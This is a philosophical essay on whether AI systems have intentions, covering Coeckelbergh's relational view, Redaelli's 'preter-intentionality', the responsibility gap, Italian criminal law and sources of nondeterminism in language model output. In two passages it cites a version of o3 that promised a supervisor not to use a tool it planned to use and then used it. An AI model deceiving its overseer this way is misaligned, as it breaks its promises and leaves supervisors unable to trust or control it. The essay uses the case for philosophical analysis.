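Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, mainly wants Verbeek to change some of his wording, whereas Peterson and Spahn wanted him to give up a claim about artefacts. In *Introduction to Philosophy of Technology* (2019), Coeckelbergh accepts that technologies mediate morality. Redaelli reports that he thinks Verbeek could have avoided some objections by keeping to that claim and dropping expressions such as "morality of things" and "moral agency of things".

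We can apply this to the conclusion that Peterson and Spahn attacked. "Moral agency is distributed over both humans and technological artefacts" becomes "Technologies help to shape people's moral decisions". Peterson and Spahn could accept the new sentence, and Verbeek could still use the ultrasound scan to illustrate it. But the rewording doesn't answer Peterson's point about the Matterhorn, which also shapes climbers' decisions, so Verbeek would still have to explain what is special about technology.

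Verbeek's vocabulary is useful because it can shake readers out of their usual view of technology. Coeckelbergh once wrote in much the same way. In *The Public Thing* (2009), he drew on Hannah Arendt and Bruno Latour to argue that artefacts "speak" and "act". Arendt thought the telescope had changed how people think, because it let them treat the earth as if from outside. Coeckelbergh wrote that the telescope "acted" in that sense, although nobody could call it an agent. He added that speaking and acting in this sense are different from having agency or intentionality. The warning is clear enough, but readers who see only the claim that things act will misunderstand that claim, as some readers misunderstood Verbeek.

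The same care with words would help in describing chatbots. Someone who knows only that a chatbot's reply reassured a user should say "the reply reassured her" rather than "the chatbot tried to reassure her", which attributes an aim to the chatbot. But this advice concerns what to say on limited evidence, and it leaves open whether chatbots ever do try to reassure anyone.

### Rescue dogs and moral agency

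Coeckelbergh's 2019 book also discusses Floridi, Sanders and Sullins, who think some artificial systems are moral agents. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Sullins regards a guide dog as praiseworthy in its own right and sees a parallel with robots. In a passage Redaelli quotes, Coeckelbergh writes that one could accuse all three of confusing morally relevant actions with moral agency. Rescue dogs and robots do things that matter morally, but on this argument only persons or human beings can be moral agents.

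He presents this as a case someone could make. He adds that Floridi and Sullins could reply that the definition is too human-centred, that moral agency does not require the kind of freedom Johnson demands, or that some artificial agents already meet the conditions.

Part of the argument is hard to deny, since a seat belt saves lives, which matters morally, and yet is not an agent of any kind. But Sullins's three conditions require more than morally relevant effects, so the argument succeeds against him only if moral agency is reserved for persons, which he disputes.

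The distinction is more useful when applied to intentions. A dog that digs a survivor out of the rubble saves a life, and it also finds the person it could smell. These are two descriptions of one action, like those of Anscombe's man at the pump. The dog probably finds the person intentionally, but it doesn't intentionally save a life if it has no idea that the person is dying. A shop's AI agent might similarly intend to send a refund without intending to treat the customer fairly. We can't infer what a machine intends from how much its actions matter to us.

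### What a machine counts as

Coeckelbergh's own approach concerns moral standing, which includes whether we owe a thing moral consideration and whether it can be a moral agent. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, starts from the way philosophers usually settle such matters:

1. This entity has a certain property, such as consciousness.
2. Anything with that property has a certain moral status.
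3. So this entity has that status.

Coeckelbergh doubts both premises because we can't observe another being's consciousness directly and have no "Book of Values" in which to look up which properties matter. He includes Floridi, Sanders and Sullins among those who rely on these premises. Sullins doesn't fit this group well, however, because his test for intentions depends on what observers need in order to explain a robot's behaviour.

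Coeckelbergh also thinks this way of reasoning explains too little of what people do. Owners of Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and elderly people with Paro, a care robot that looks like a baby seal, usually know that it is a machine. Yet they stroke it, talk to it as they would to a pet or a baby, and take care that it doesn't fall. People also ascribe good and bad intentions to robots they deal with. A philosopher who looks only at properties has to say that all these people are mistaken.

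Coeckelbergh proposes to look at relations instead. He warns that a theory defining each robot by its relations to other things could become as abstract and dogmatic as one defining it by its properties. He is more interested in the relation between the robot and the person deciding what it is. How the robot appears to her depends partly on what was in place before she met it, such as the words her language offers, the habits of the people around her and the technology she grew up with. Suppose a nursing home resident calls Paro "he" and a nurse calls it "the machine". Each term already carries a moral attitude, and the other residents may encourage the resident's attachment to Paro or disapprove of it.

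On this view, "mere machine" is one way of seeing the robot and has no automatic priority over the others. Coeckelbergh thinks people have to compare these ways of seeing in particular situations, with the help of those who live and work with the robot, rather than treat them all as equally good. He is also not an enthusiast for robot companions, and doubts that people's relations with robots will ever make the kind of moral demand that another person's presence does.

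In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) state the view more boldly, saying that people first treat something as mattering and only afterwards "find" the properties that seem to justify this. Coeckelbergh adds that language helps create moral status, because people confer that status partly by declaring it.

Several critics reply that the relational view still relies on properties. Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that how we relate to something depends on its properties, so the relational view is a version of the older, property-based view. Paro's owners, for example, cuddle it because it is soft and responds to them. Sven Nyholm grants that we seldom reason from properties to moral consideration, but thinks that a being's mental properties still help determine which treatment is appropriate.

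Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to do without properties, only to change their role. *Towards a social-relational approach*, an earlier statement of the view, also keeps an entity's features as criteria but treats them as "features-as-experienced-by-us". This answers Sætra's point about the router, since softness is something people experience, but it doesn't answer Nyholm's. If Paro could feel pain, dropping it would be wrong even if nobody had ever experienced it as a creature in pain.

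### Can a relation supply an intention?

Coeckelbergh offers no direct answer to whether the chatbot tried to reassure the woman, and he is open about not answering such questions directly. In the 2013 article he proposes to challenge the question about properties, and he titles a section of the 2019 book "Changing the Question".

How much we lose by the change depends on which facts people can create by treating something in a certain way. Two people are married because an official declared them so and others accept it, and a banknote is money for a similar reason. Moral standing might be partly like this, at least where it involves rights that a society grants. An intention to act is different. When a jury finds that a defendant meant to start a fire, its verdict makes him legally guilty but doesn't change whether he meant to. That is why we can say that a jury convicted an innocent man.

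The same goes for a chatbot. A woman who confides in it might experience it as kind, while her brother, reading the same replies, might experience it as a program that flatters people. If intentions depended on these relations, the same reply would be an attempt to comfort her in her relation to the chatbot but not in his. It is simpler to say that they disagree and that at least one of them is wrong. Dennett, who also gives interpreters a large role, avoids this difficulty by testing interpretations against the system's later behavior.

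Coeckelbergh replies that the properties approach asks for knowledge we can't have. He says the gap between us and another mind is already bridged once we stand in a relation to it, because living with something gives us a practical, mostly unspoken knowledge of it. This is often true. People who have kept a dog for ten years know a good deal about what it wants. But a woman may also live for ten years with a man who married her for her money and not learn this from living with him. She can find out from his letters or bank statements, which are evidence well short of certainty. Coeckelbergh agrees that nobody needs absolute certainty about other minds, so the difficulty of observing intentions directly is no reason to stop looking for evidence of them.

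Critics also accuse the approach of relativism, since moral standing seems to vary with the society that ascribes it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh respond that status becomes a stable social fact, and that within a community only some statements about it make sense. They prefer to call their position pluralism, because people can share norms and still apply them differently. But stability is not enough to answer the objection, because a society with a settled vocabulary could agree for centuries that fish feel nothing even if fish do feel pain.

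The approach does explain why the question comes up. People ask whether a chatbot meant to be encouraging, but not whether a spreadsheet did, partly because developers present chatbots in a chat window, give them names and train them to write "I". People might ask much less often if the same network had a different design around it.

### Meaning without an author

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023) have since applied their approach to language models. In *ChatGPT*, they point to an assumption that enthusiasts and sceptics share. Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, took a chatbot's statements as signs that it was sentient. Others reply that such programs only appear to understand. Both sides suppose that there is a reality behind the appearance, which we have to discover before we can decide what to do. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel trace this idea to Plato's cave and find it again in Searle's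 Chinese Room. They recommend dropping the contrast between appearance and reality and instead describing how users, developers, companies, language and software produce text together.

They also think that this text can have meaning without an author's intention behind it. Gunkel, in *AI Signals The Death Of The Author*, bases this on the French critic Roland Barthes, who argued in 1967 that readers, not authors, give a text its unity. Gunkel says the idea of the author as an authority over meaning is fairly recent and owes much to the printing press and copyright law. We have no access to what Shakespeare intended with *Hamlet*, so we interpret the play and then credit him with our interpretation. Gunkel adds that words get their meaning from other words, as in a dictionary, which defines "tree" as "a woody perennial plant".

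Gunkel's view contradicts Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a language model's words mean nothing because no suitable intention lies behind them. If readers supply the meaning, then "your interview" in the chatbot's reply to the interviewee can be about her interview whether or not the chatbot intended anything. For the same reason, the fact that the reply makes sense is no evidence that the chatbot intended anything.

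Lederman and Mahowald's objection to relying on readers applies here too, since wind-blown marks in the sand can be just as readable as a sentence. A newer difficulty comes from AI agents that write notes for their own later use. Suppose a shop's agent writes "courier lost parcel, refund on Friday" and acts on it three days later, and no human ever opens the file. If meaning requires a reader, either the note means nothing or the network counts as its reader. The first is hard to reconcile with how well the note works. The second raises again the question Gunkel hoped to set aside, of what a thing must be like inside to read.

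Giving up the contrast between appearance and reality would also cause problems. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel say they don't deny that there are things in the world for texts to be about, so they can presumably agree that a train left at 9:40 even if a chatbot told a passenger 10:15. We need the same contrast for intentions. When the late version of o3 promised a supervisor not to use a tool it already planned to use, it appeared to intend to keep its word. The promise may be the joint product of a company, a user and a network, but the supervisor also wants to know whether the model will use the tool.

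Their account is better suited to questions of authorship and power. It draws attention to the companies that decide which texts a model learns from and what it may write, and it fits the way people now draft documents by adjusting prompts. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2025) pursue these themes at book length in *Communicative AI*, where they ask, among other things, whether language models are authors.

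### Why users see intentions

A relational approach requires an account of how people come to see a machine as having intentions. In *Noosemia*, De Santis and Rizzi (2025) name this experience with generative AI "noosemia": a user attributes intentionality, agency or even an inner life to a system because of how well it uses language, how complex it is and how little she can see of its workings. Physical resemblance is not the cause. This distinguishes a chatbot from Paro, whose fur and eyes account for much of the effect.

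De Santis and Rizzi compare noosemia with seeing faces in clouds, with animism and with Dennett's intentional stance. The intentional stance is a strategy that people can choose, though, whereas noosemia seems to happen to a user whether or not it helps her predict anything. Noosemia can also stop, which De Santis and Rizzi call "a-noosemia". The woman might, for example, show the reply she got to a friend who has received almost the same sentences about a driving test, and no longer feel that anyone had been talking to her.

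Their proposal is theoretical, but it suggests predictions. If hidden workings make people more likely to see a mind in a chatbot, then explaining how the next token is chosen should make them less likely to see one. An experimenter could test this by giving the explanation to only one of two groups of users, then asking both groups what a chatbot had been trying to do. The questions would have to separate intentions from experience, since someone could think that a chatbot intends things but doesn't experience anything.

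We can't always tell what people believe from what they say. Larghi and Datteri give the example of a man who yells "You did not understand my request!" at a smart speaker. He may be speaking metaphorically, as people do when they say that a car refuses to start. Larghi and Datteri suggest looking for situations in which different beliefs about a machine would lead people to behave differently. For instance, if the woman believes that the chatbot was concerned about her, she might feel she ought to tell it how the interview went, but she has no reason to if "it tried to reassure me" was only a manner of speaking.

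Such research can establish how often people ascribe intentions to chatbots, which designs encourage this, and whether doing so makes people more trusting or more lonely. It is much weaker evidence about whether the machine has intentions. Suppose that 70% of users would ascribe intentions to a chatbot that had them, and 65% to an equally fluent one that had none. If one user ascribes intentions to a chatbot, the odds that it has them are then multiplied by 0.70/0.65, or about 1.08. Asking a thousand more users would add little, because they would all be reacting to the same fluent text.

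This is awkward for Cappelen and Dever and for Grzankowski and colleagues, who treat everyday ascriptions of mind as a reasonable starting point. If fluency and hidden workings are enough to make people ascribe minds to machines, people would do so whether or not machines had them. Defenders of the everyday view can answer that we also recognise one another's minds largely through language, without seeing how anyone's brain works. Explaining why people believe something does not show that they are wrong. But we have further grounds for believing that other people have minds, such as a shared biology and years of watching what they do unprompted.

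## Redaelli's preter-intentionality

Coeckelbergh advised Verbeek to change some of his terminology but keep his claims. Roberto Redaelli went further and gave up "composite intentionality", a term he had defended two years earlier. He now uses "preter-intentionality" for machine behaviour that goes beyond human intentions but remains causally tied to them.

### Why Redaelli changed terms

In 2022 Redaelli thought that composite intentionality suited AI even better than it suited older technologies, because AI systems adapt their behaviour to the conditions in which they work. He already held that a machine's directedness cannot be reduced to the intentions of its designers or users. He said Peterson and Spahn's objections came from a misreading and that they had overlooked the "co-" in "co-shape". At the end he admitted that the term "composite intentionality" was ambiguous, but he still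 recommended it.

By 2024 Redaelli had replaced the term "composite intentionality" with "preter-intentionality", though his view had hardly changed. PhilTech's *From Intentionality to Preter-intentionality in generative AI* (2024) announced a talk on the new term in Tallinn that May. The main article, *Intentionality gap and preter-intentionality in generative artificial intelligence* (Redaelli 2025), came out online in July 2024 and in print the following April. In the Italian companion piece, Redaelli explains that the old term still leaves room for the idea that machines have intentions to act. He gives Peterson and Spahn's criticisms as an example of this misreading, which he had come to blame on the term.

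He also mentions a problem that Verbeek never fully solved. A machine's intentionality supposedly already contains its designers' intentions, so it is unclear how it can combine with human intentionality to form a composite without counting the designers' intentions twice. Giving the result a new name doesn't remove this difficulty.

The name comes from the philosopher Carmine Di Martino, who used "preterintentional" to describe how technologies changed the humans who made them. The makers of the first stone tools, for instance, did not intend to change their own species.

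### The intentionality gap

Redaelli uses "intentionality gap" for the difficulty of tracing what an AI system does back to the intentions of its developers and users. He gives two reasons for it. AI systems are increasingly autonomous, which makes it harder to hold people responsible for what the systems do. It is also harder to reconstruct how a system reached a result than it was with "good old-fashioned AI", which followed rules that programmers had written out. If an old booking program recommended a hotel with a pool to a family, an engineer could find the line of code that produced the recommendation, but a language model has no such line.

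Autonomy and opacity don't always go together. A thermostat runs for years without help but is easy to understand. An image generator is opaque but not very autonomous, because it makes pictures only when asked, so the argument for a gap in its case depends almost entirely on opacity. A shop's AI agent that writes to couriers without being asked is both autonomous and opaque.

The gap could also mean either that people cannot trace a system's behaviour to anyone's intentions, or that part of the behaviour has no source in anyone's intentions. Archaeologists who dig up a bronze instrument may be unable to say what each wheel was for, although every purpose it had came from its makers. Redaelli needs the second, stronger claim, that some of the machine's behaviour exceeds what people intended, and opacity alone is poor evidence for that. The black cloud over the harbour is better evidence,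 because we can ask the user whether she had a cloud in mind.

She may say she hadn't thought about the weather. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) had already used "intentionality gap" for a problem of this kind on the user's side. People who ask a language model for a finished text skip the planning they would have done to write it themselves, so they judge the result without having formed clear intentions. In such cases the output fills in something the user had left open rather than overriding an intention. Much of what goes "beyond" users' intentions is probably like this, and it need not be remarkable, since people who order a taxi usually have no intentions about its colour either.

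### Matthias's responsibility gap

Redaelli's point about autonomy relies on a problem Matthias raised in *The responsibility gap* (2004), that of who is responsible for what learning machines do. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, we would not blame her, and society bears the loss.

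Matthias thinks learning machines make such cases much more common. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in a tower block leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed, so nobody could have predicted the wait. The manufacturer may be at fault for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but that is a different complaint. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. Machines that learn by trial and error have to make errors to learn, so an error isn't necessarily a sign of bad design. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

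Matthias also contrasts neural networks with older expert systems, whose rules people can inspect and correct, so his article already contains both of Redaelli's grounds. But he draws a conclusion only about people. He writes that the gap concerns "the human part of the human–machine relationship", and he attributes no intentionality to the lift. A lack of human control is no reason to think that something has a direction of its own, whether it is a lift or an avalanche.

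Matthias's machines also differ from most generative models in that they keep learning while people use them. Redaelli likewise writes that machine learning lets the latest systems change their behaviour as they interact with their surroundings. This describes the lift better than the chatbot that comforted the woman before her interview, because the chatbot's weights would normally stay fixed while she typed.

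Other writers think the responsibility gap is less new, or smaller, than Matthias supposed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call his problem the "culpability gap", in which something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. They point out that bureaucracies and companies produced such gaps long before machines could learn. *Crimes without criminals* sorts the harms that AI systems cause into easy, medium and hard cases, and finds a culpability gap only in the hard ones, where no human planned the harm or could have foreseen it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. If these writers are right, Redaelli's first ground holds for fewer cases than his general wording suggests.

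His second ground, opacity, is closer to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call gaps in accountability. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to explain her diagnosis to a patient, or a government office its decision to the public. Their remaining gap, in "active responsibility", arises when engineers or users are not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. None of their four gaps is between human intentions and a machine's.

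### The legal category

"Preter-intentionality" combines the Latin *praeter*, "beyond", with *intendere*, "to turn or tend towards". English writers used the adjective "preterintentional" in the 17th century, but it soon fell out of use. Italian lawyers still use the Italian equivalent. Article 43 of the Italian criminal code, in UNODC's *Penal Code of Italy* (2014), distinguishes three kinds of crime by how the result relates to what the person willed.

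| Kind of crime | The code's gloss | Relation to the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | "According to the intention" | The person foresaw and willed it | He hits a man to kill him, and the man dies |
| Preterintentional | "Beyond the intention" | It is more serious than the one he willed | He hits a man to hurt him, and the man dies |
| Negligent | "Against the intention" | He did not will it, but caused it through carelessness or by breaking a rule | He drops a crate from a roof without looking, and it kills a man |

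According to Fuscaldo (2024), the category of preterintentional crime applies only where a statute expressly says so, which in Italy means homicide and abortion. So a vandal who means to break a window but burns down the house has not committed a preterintentional crime.

Italian judges disagree about when an attacker is responsible for a death he did not intend. Granocchia (2024) discusses two 2023 judgments by the same section of Italy's Court of Cassation. In one case, a man had punched another in the face, and the victim fell, hit his head and died. The attacker argued that it was unconstitutional to punish him for a death merely because he had caused it. The court followed the prevailing view that the law itself presumes such a death to be foreseeable, so an attacker cannot plead that he could not have foreseen it. In the other case, also a fatal beating, the court rejected this presumption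 and held that an attacker is responsible for the death only if it was foreseeable and avoidable in the actual circumstances. Granocchia reports that legal scholars unanimously criticise the presumption.

### What the new term is meant to do

Redaelli takes only the basic pattern from the law: someone wills one thing, and something further follows that is causally linked to it but that he did not pursue. He wants the term to convey that the directing role of AI systems in people's experience exceeds the human intentions that started it, though it is still causally tied to them, and that the systems have no conscious intention of their own in exceeding them. If we counted the user and the machine as a single actor, he writes, their joint action would be intentional on the human side and non-intentional on the machine's.

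Redaelli's position is between that of Johnson, for whom computers are extensions of human agency, and that of Sullins, who ascribes intentions to robots on the basis of their behaviour. But the word "preter-intentional" only means going beyond an intention, which is compatible with having one's own. An assistant who deliberately books a better hotel than her boss asked for has gone beyond his intention. A machine could do the same with human intentions. Redaelli excludes this possibility separately, mainly because artificial systems are not conscious.

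Interpretationists would not accept that reason, because their test for intentions does not require consciousness. The late version of o3, which planned to break its promise and then broke it, is a difficult case for Redaelli. If it was pursuing an aim of its own, its behaviour went beyond human intentions but was not preter-intentional in his sense. We therefore have to find out whether a system has intentions before we can call its behaviour preter-intentional.

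Redaelli also keeps some of the vocabulary that led readers to misunderstand Verbeek, and they could misunderstand Redaelli in the same way. Redaelli still writes of an "AI intentionality" that incorporates and transcends human intentionality, and says in the Italian article that we need concepts that grant learning machines "a certain moral agency".

### An excess that developers want

Redaelli denies that preter-intentional behaviour is simply an unintended consequence, like a medicine's side effects. He bases his argument on generative adversarial networks, whose programmers deliberately seek unforeseeable results when they want original pictures. Some designers increase the variety by switching off randomly chosen parts of a network. Redaelli therefore calls the preter-intentionality of such systems "congenital", or built in from the start.

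The argument shows that the surplus is not an accident, but it switches between two descriptions of the result. Suppose a gardener scatters mixed wildflower seeds because he wants an unplanned meadow, and poppies come up by the gate. He intended the meadow to be unplanned, but he did not intend the poppies by the gate. As Anscombe's examples showed, a result can be intentional under one description and not under another. Likewise, the programmers intended their system to make original pictures, so its originality does not go beyond their intentions. They did not intend this particular picture, though they happen to welcome it. We can describe both with the ordinary words "intended" and "unintended".

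Redaelli cites *Unintentional intentionality* (2023), by Terzidis, Fabrocini and Lee, for the claim that programmers cannot know the results. But they take a different view of intention, arguing that if we look only at the outcome of an artistic process, the artist's intentionality is irrelevant as long as people agree that the work has aesthetic value. Redaelli's argument depends on the process, because only the programmers' wish for surprises distinguishes the surplus from a side effect.

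Redaelli uses the example to argue against Johnson's talk of "risky behavior", which he thinks overlooks the active character of technologies and the abilities that emerge in them. But people can take a risk in seeking something they want. Fireworks are no safer because their maker wants every display to be a surprise. Johnson could say that developers who want unforeseeable pictures have chosen the risk along with the originality, which is, if anything, a reason to hold them more responsible.

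Generative models also do many unexpected things that their developers don't want. For example, developers work to make chatbots less likely to give travellers the wrong departure time. Redaelli himself mentions systems that lose the values their designers built into them. The argument from adversarial networks covers original pictures, but it doesn't show that these failures are more than unintended consequences.

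### Where the legal analogy fails

In Italian law, the man who intended the blows is the same man whose act went further than he intended. Redaelli instead assigns the intention to people and the excess to a machine. A closer parallel would be a restaurant owner who asks a chatbot for a slightly unkind review of a rival and posts it unread. The review falsely claims that the rival poisoned a customer. Much like the man who threw the punch, the owner did far more harm than he intended, although the Italian category doesn't extend to reviews. We can say that the owner's act went beyond his intention without ascribing any kind of intentionality to the chatbot.

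In law, the graver result is also unwelcome by definition, whereas the user who gets a black cloud over her harbour may be delighted. People who admire a generated picture often credit the machine with such surprises, while an Italian court holds the person who started the act responsible for the unintended result. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) notes that generative AI can produce novel and valuable work that departs from the intentions of both programmers and prompters. Its analyses of two large text collections indicate that English-language authors and journalists have become comfortable calling AI creative, though some theorists insist that this is only "pseudo-creativity".

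Redaelli's preter-intentionality also differs from the legal category in foreseeability. One of the judgments that Granocchia discusses presumes that the attacker could have foreseen the death and the other requires proof of this, but both use foreseeability to link him to the death. On the stricter view, a death that nobody could have foreseen is not preterintentional homicide. Redaelli's main examples are results that nobody could have foreseen in detail, so they fall outside the category from which he takes the name.

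The causal link is also looser. Under Article 41 of the code that UNODC reproduces, a later cause breaks the link between a person's act and the result if that cause alone was sufficient to produce the result. Redaelli doesn't explain what would break the link between a machine's behaviour and human intentions. Without such a limit, the link will nearly always hold, because people built every machine.

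Redaelli can fairly answer that he wanted the general meaning of the word, "going beyond the intention of the person who acts", not the legal doctrine. But we learn very little about AI systems from the general meaning. The gardener's meadow also exists because of human intentions, goes beyond them and has no intentions of its own. Redaelli could exclude it by pointing out that AI systems produce original texts and pictures, adapt to what people write and direct what people think and do. These features describe the systems, but we can list them without the term. "Preter-intentional" adds only that the output did not come from anyone's intention. By contrast, we learn something about how a coding model works from the finding that it represents its next task before starting it.

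The term may still be useful as a warning. People easily infer that if nobody intended something, the machine must have. Someone who calls the black cloud preter-intentional says that it was unplanned and explicitly declines to infer that the machine intended it.

### Responsibility

The legal category exists to determine what a person is responsible for, but Redaelli expressly sets this question aside in the Italian article. He had discussed it in much more detail in 2022, when he proposed "composite responsibility" to go with composite intentionality and hoped it would help close Matthias's responsibility gap.

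On that proposal, anyone assessing a harm should consider everyone who contributed to it, including manufacturers, programmers and users, and the part the technology played. Redaelli thinks the technology's part is harder to separate out with AI than with simple tools. If rescuers pull a child out of a well with a rope, the rope is merely a cause of the rescue. A self-driving car that chooses between two collisions is harder to assess, because it responds to unforeseen situations and many people helped to put it on the road. Redaelli also wants to include harms that arise when machines interact with one another, so that investigators can trace the people who built and used those machines. He regards responsibility as shared and thinks this calls for clear ethical principles that bind everyone who develops or uses AI.

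Redaelli rejects the idea that any of this makes the machine responsible, because it could excuse designers and users. His example is software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend and may discriminate because of the data behind it. Only the people who chose the data are responsible for that choice. He writes that when a technology realises different values from those its designers intended, the discrepancy gives people new responsibilities without freeing them from their old ones.

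This is sensible, but it includes no method for dividing responsibility. Suppose a travel company advertises a beach with a generated picture that includes a lifeguard tower. The real beach has no lifeguard, and a guest who relied on the picture gets into trouble in the sea. Under composite responsibility, we would consider both the company, which didn't check the picture, and the developers, who may have known that their system adds such details. To decide how much blame each deserves, we need to know what they could have foreseen and prevented. Calling the tower preter-intentional tells us that neither the company nor the machine meant to deceive anyone, but it doesn't make the company any less careless.

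Redaelli also changed his emphasis between the two proposals. In 2022 he treated the responsibility gap as a problem that a better concept could help to solve. In the later article, he uses the difficulty of assigning responsibility to people as one of his grounds for the intentionality gap. The positions are compatible, because a task can be difficult and still possible. Redaelli's own argument implies that developers who deliberately build a system to surprise them cannot use the surprise as a general excuse, although a developer who has read only the later article might claim that nobody is responsible for preter-intentional results.

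Lawyers may find recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, a better model for such developers than preterintention, because it doesn't require them to have intended a lesser harm. In the criminal law chapter of *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) turn from the responsibility gap to recklessness and "deployment-based culpability".

### Reception

Other writers have so far made little use of preter-intentionality. In mid-2026, the University of Milan's repository listed eight Scopus citations of the main article. Mykhailov's *Editorial for the Topical Collection "Postphenomenology in the Age of AI"* (2025) cites the article once, together with his own work with Liberati, as an example of recent research on subjects such as technological intentionality, but doesn't discuss preter-intentionality or the intentionality gap. There appears to be no published criticism of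 either idea from 2025 or 2026, so the objections to Redaelli's proposal come mostly from older debates about Verbeek, Johnson and Matthias.

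## Whether unpredictable output calls for a new notion

Redaelli wants a new word partly because AI systems are, as he puts it, not completely predetermined. Other writers call them "non-deterministic", which can mean several things. Redaelli explains in a note that Johnson uses the term for systems whose output nobody can predict with certainty and which can behave differently when given the same input. He also quotes her remark that computers that learn come to behave in ways far beyond their programmers' understanding. Being unpredictable, varying on the same input and exceeding the programmers' understanding are separate claims. Output also surprises users partly because they write short prompts that leave most of the result open.

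| Feature | Meaning | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The same prompt can give different outputs | A lottery machine, whose workings anyone can understand | A fixed seed |
| Practical unpredictability | Nobody can tell what the output will be without running the program | The ten-thousandth digit of pi, before anyone had calculated it | Running the program once |
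| An open prompt | The request leaves details undecided | "Give me any number from one to ten", typed into a program that always answers 7 | A longer request |
| Opacity | Nobody can explain how the program reached its output | A neural network that reads a neatly written 3 correctly every time | Research on the network's internal workings |

Of the four features, only an open prompt concerns what the user intended. Sampling and opacity are features of the program, and unpredictability depends on what people know about the program. The four are easy to confuse because chatbots and image generators usually have all of them.

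### One prompt and one seed

Suppose a woman designing a Christmas card types "a fox in snow" into an image generator and sets the seed to 3. She gets a fox looking back over its shoulder at a farmhouse, a picture that neither she nor the developers foresaw. When she runs the same prompt with the same seed on the same computer, she gets the same picture. Chance plays no part in the result, but she still didn't ask for a farmhouse. The gap between her intention and the result therefore doesn't depend on randomness.

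If the program accepts 32-bit seeds, there are about 4.3 billion possible pictures for her prompt. The program and its settings determine each one in advance, just as mathematics determines the digits of pi. At one picture a second, she would need 136 years to look at them all.

Terzidis, Fabrocini and Lee claim that random processes make an AI-generated artwork fully independent of human creativity. If they were right, fixing the random seed would take away that independence even if the picture stayed the same, which is a problem for their claim.

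The second run also raises a difficulty for Redaelli. The woman now knows that seed 3 produces the farmhouse, so if she uses it again to get that picture, she intends the result. The network does the same calculation as before, but its output no longer goes beyond her intention. "Preter-intentional" therefore describes how an output relates to what somebody had in mind, and the same machine behaviour can be preter-intentional the first time and not the second. Yet Redaelli calls preter-intentionality "congenital" in generative systems. He could reply that he means their capacity to surprise people, which remains after one picture has become familiar, but a kaleidoscope also has that capacity.

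### Why replies vary at temperature zero

Setting a language model's temperature to zero should make its replies repeatable without a seed, because the program then always takes the highest-scoring token. In practice, the replies often differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times, so two replies chosen at random had a less than 8% chance of matching.

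All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth, May 11, 1918. The model then gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 replies and "New York City" in the other eight.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the steps. If a program adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0 because rounding drops the 0.1, but if it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. When the researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were exactly the same. This counts against the explanation many engineers had accepted, that replies vary because the chip's parallel parts finish their work in an unpredictable order.

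They traced the variation to other people's requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software groups the additions differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so a change in traffic can slightly change the scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one comes first, and the network then continues a different text. When the researchers made the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

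*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and type of graphics chips also affect the replies. Replies vary more in models that write out their reasoning, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought and a different answer. Engineers can prevent this variation, but doing so slows the replies. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that lets users set a seed for each request and get repeatable text even above temperature zero, though it runs about 34% slower on average.

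Nobody would explain the eight "New York City" replies by saying the model had a different intention in those runs. The repaired version writes the same text every time, but that text is no closer to anyone's intentions, since no engineer planned what the model would say about Feynman.

### What the request leaves open

The woman asked for a fox in snow and got one. A sleeping or leaping fox would have fulfilled her intention equally well, because she intended a kind of picture, not a particular one. As with the gardener's meadow, she intended the result as "a fox in snow" but not as "a fox looking back at a farmhouse". It is therefore hard to say what in the picture exceeds her intention.

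Suppose a woman asks an image generator for a fox in the snow but doesn't mention that the picture is for a Christmas card. If the fox is standing in a green field, the picture falls short of her intention. If it is standing in snow with a bloody rabbit in its jaws, the picture matches her words but goes against her unstated aim, because it is useless for the card. The picture might also be far better than anything she had imagined. She could naturally call that "beyond my intention", but this would mainly be a compliment, since she wanted a good picture all along.

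If every detail an intention leaves open counts as going beyond it, then nearly everything people do is preter-intentional, including ordering a taxi without choosing its colour.

Redaelli could reply that the woman contributed too little to be credited with the whole composition just because it fits her description. She typed four words, and a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than a million dots. Redaelli would be right about that, but to credit the machine with a direction of its own, we would need to know where the rest of the picture came from.

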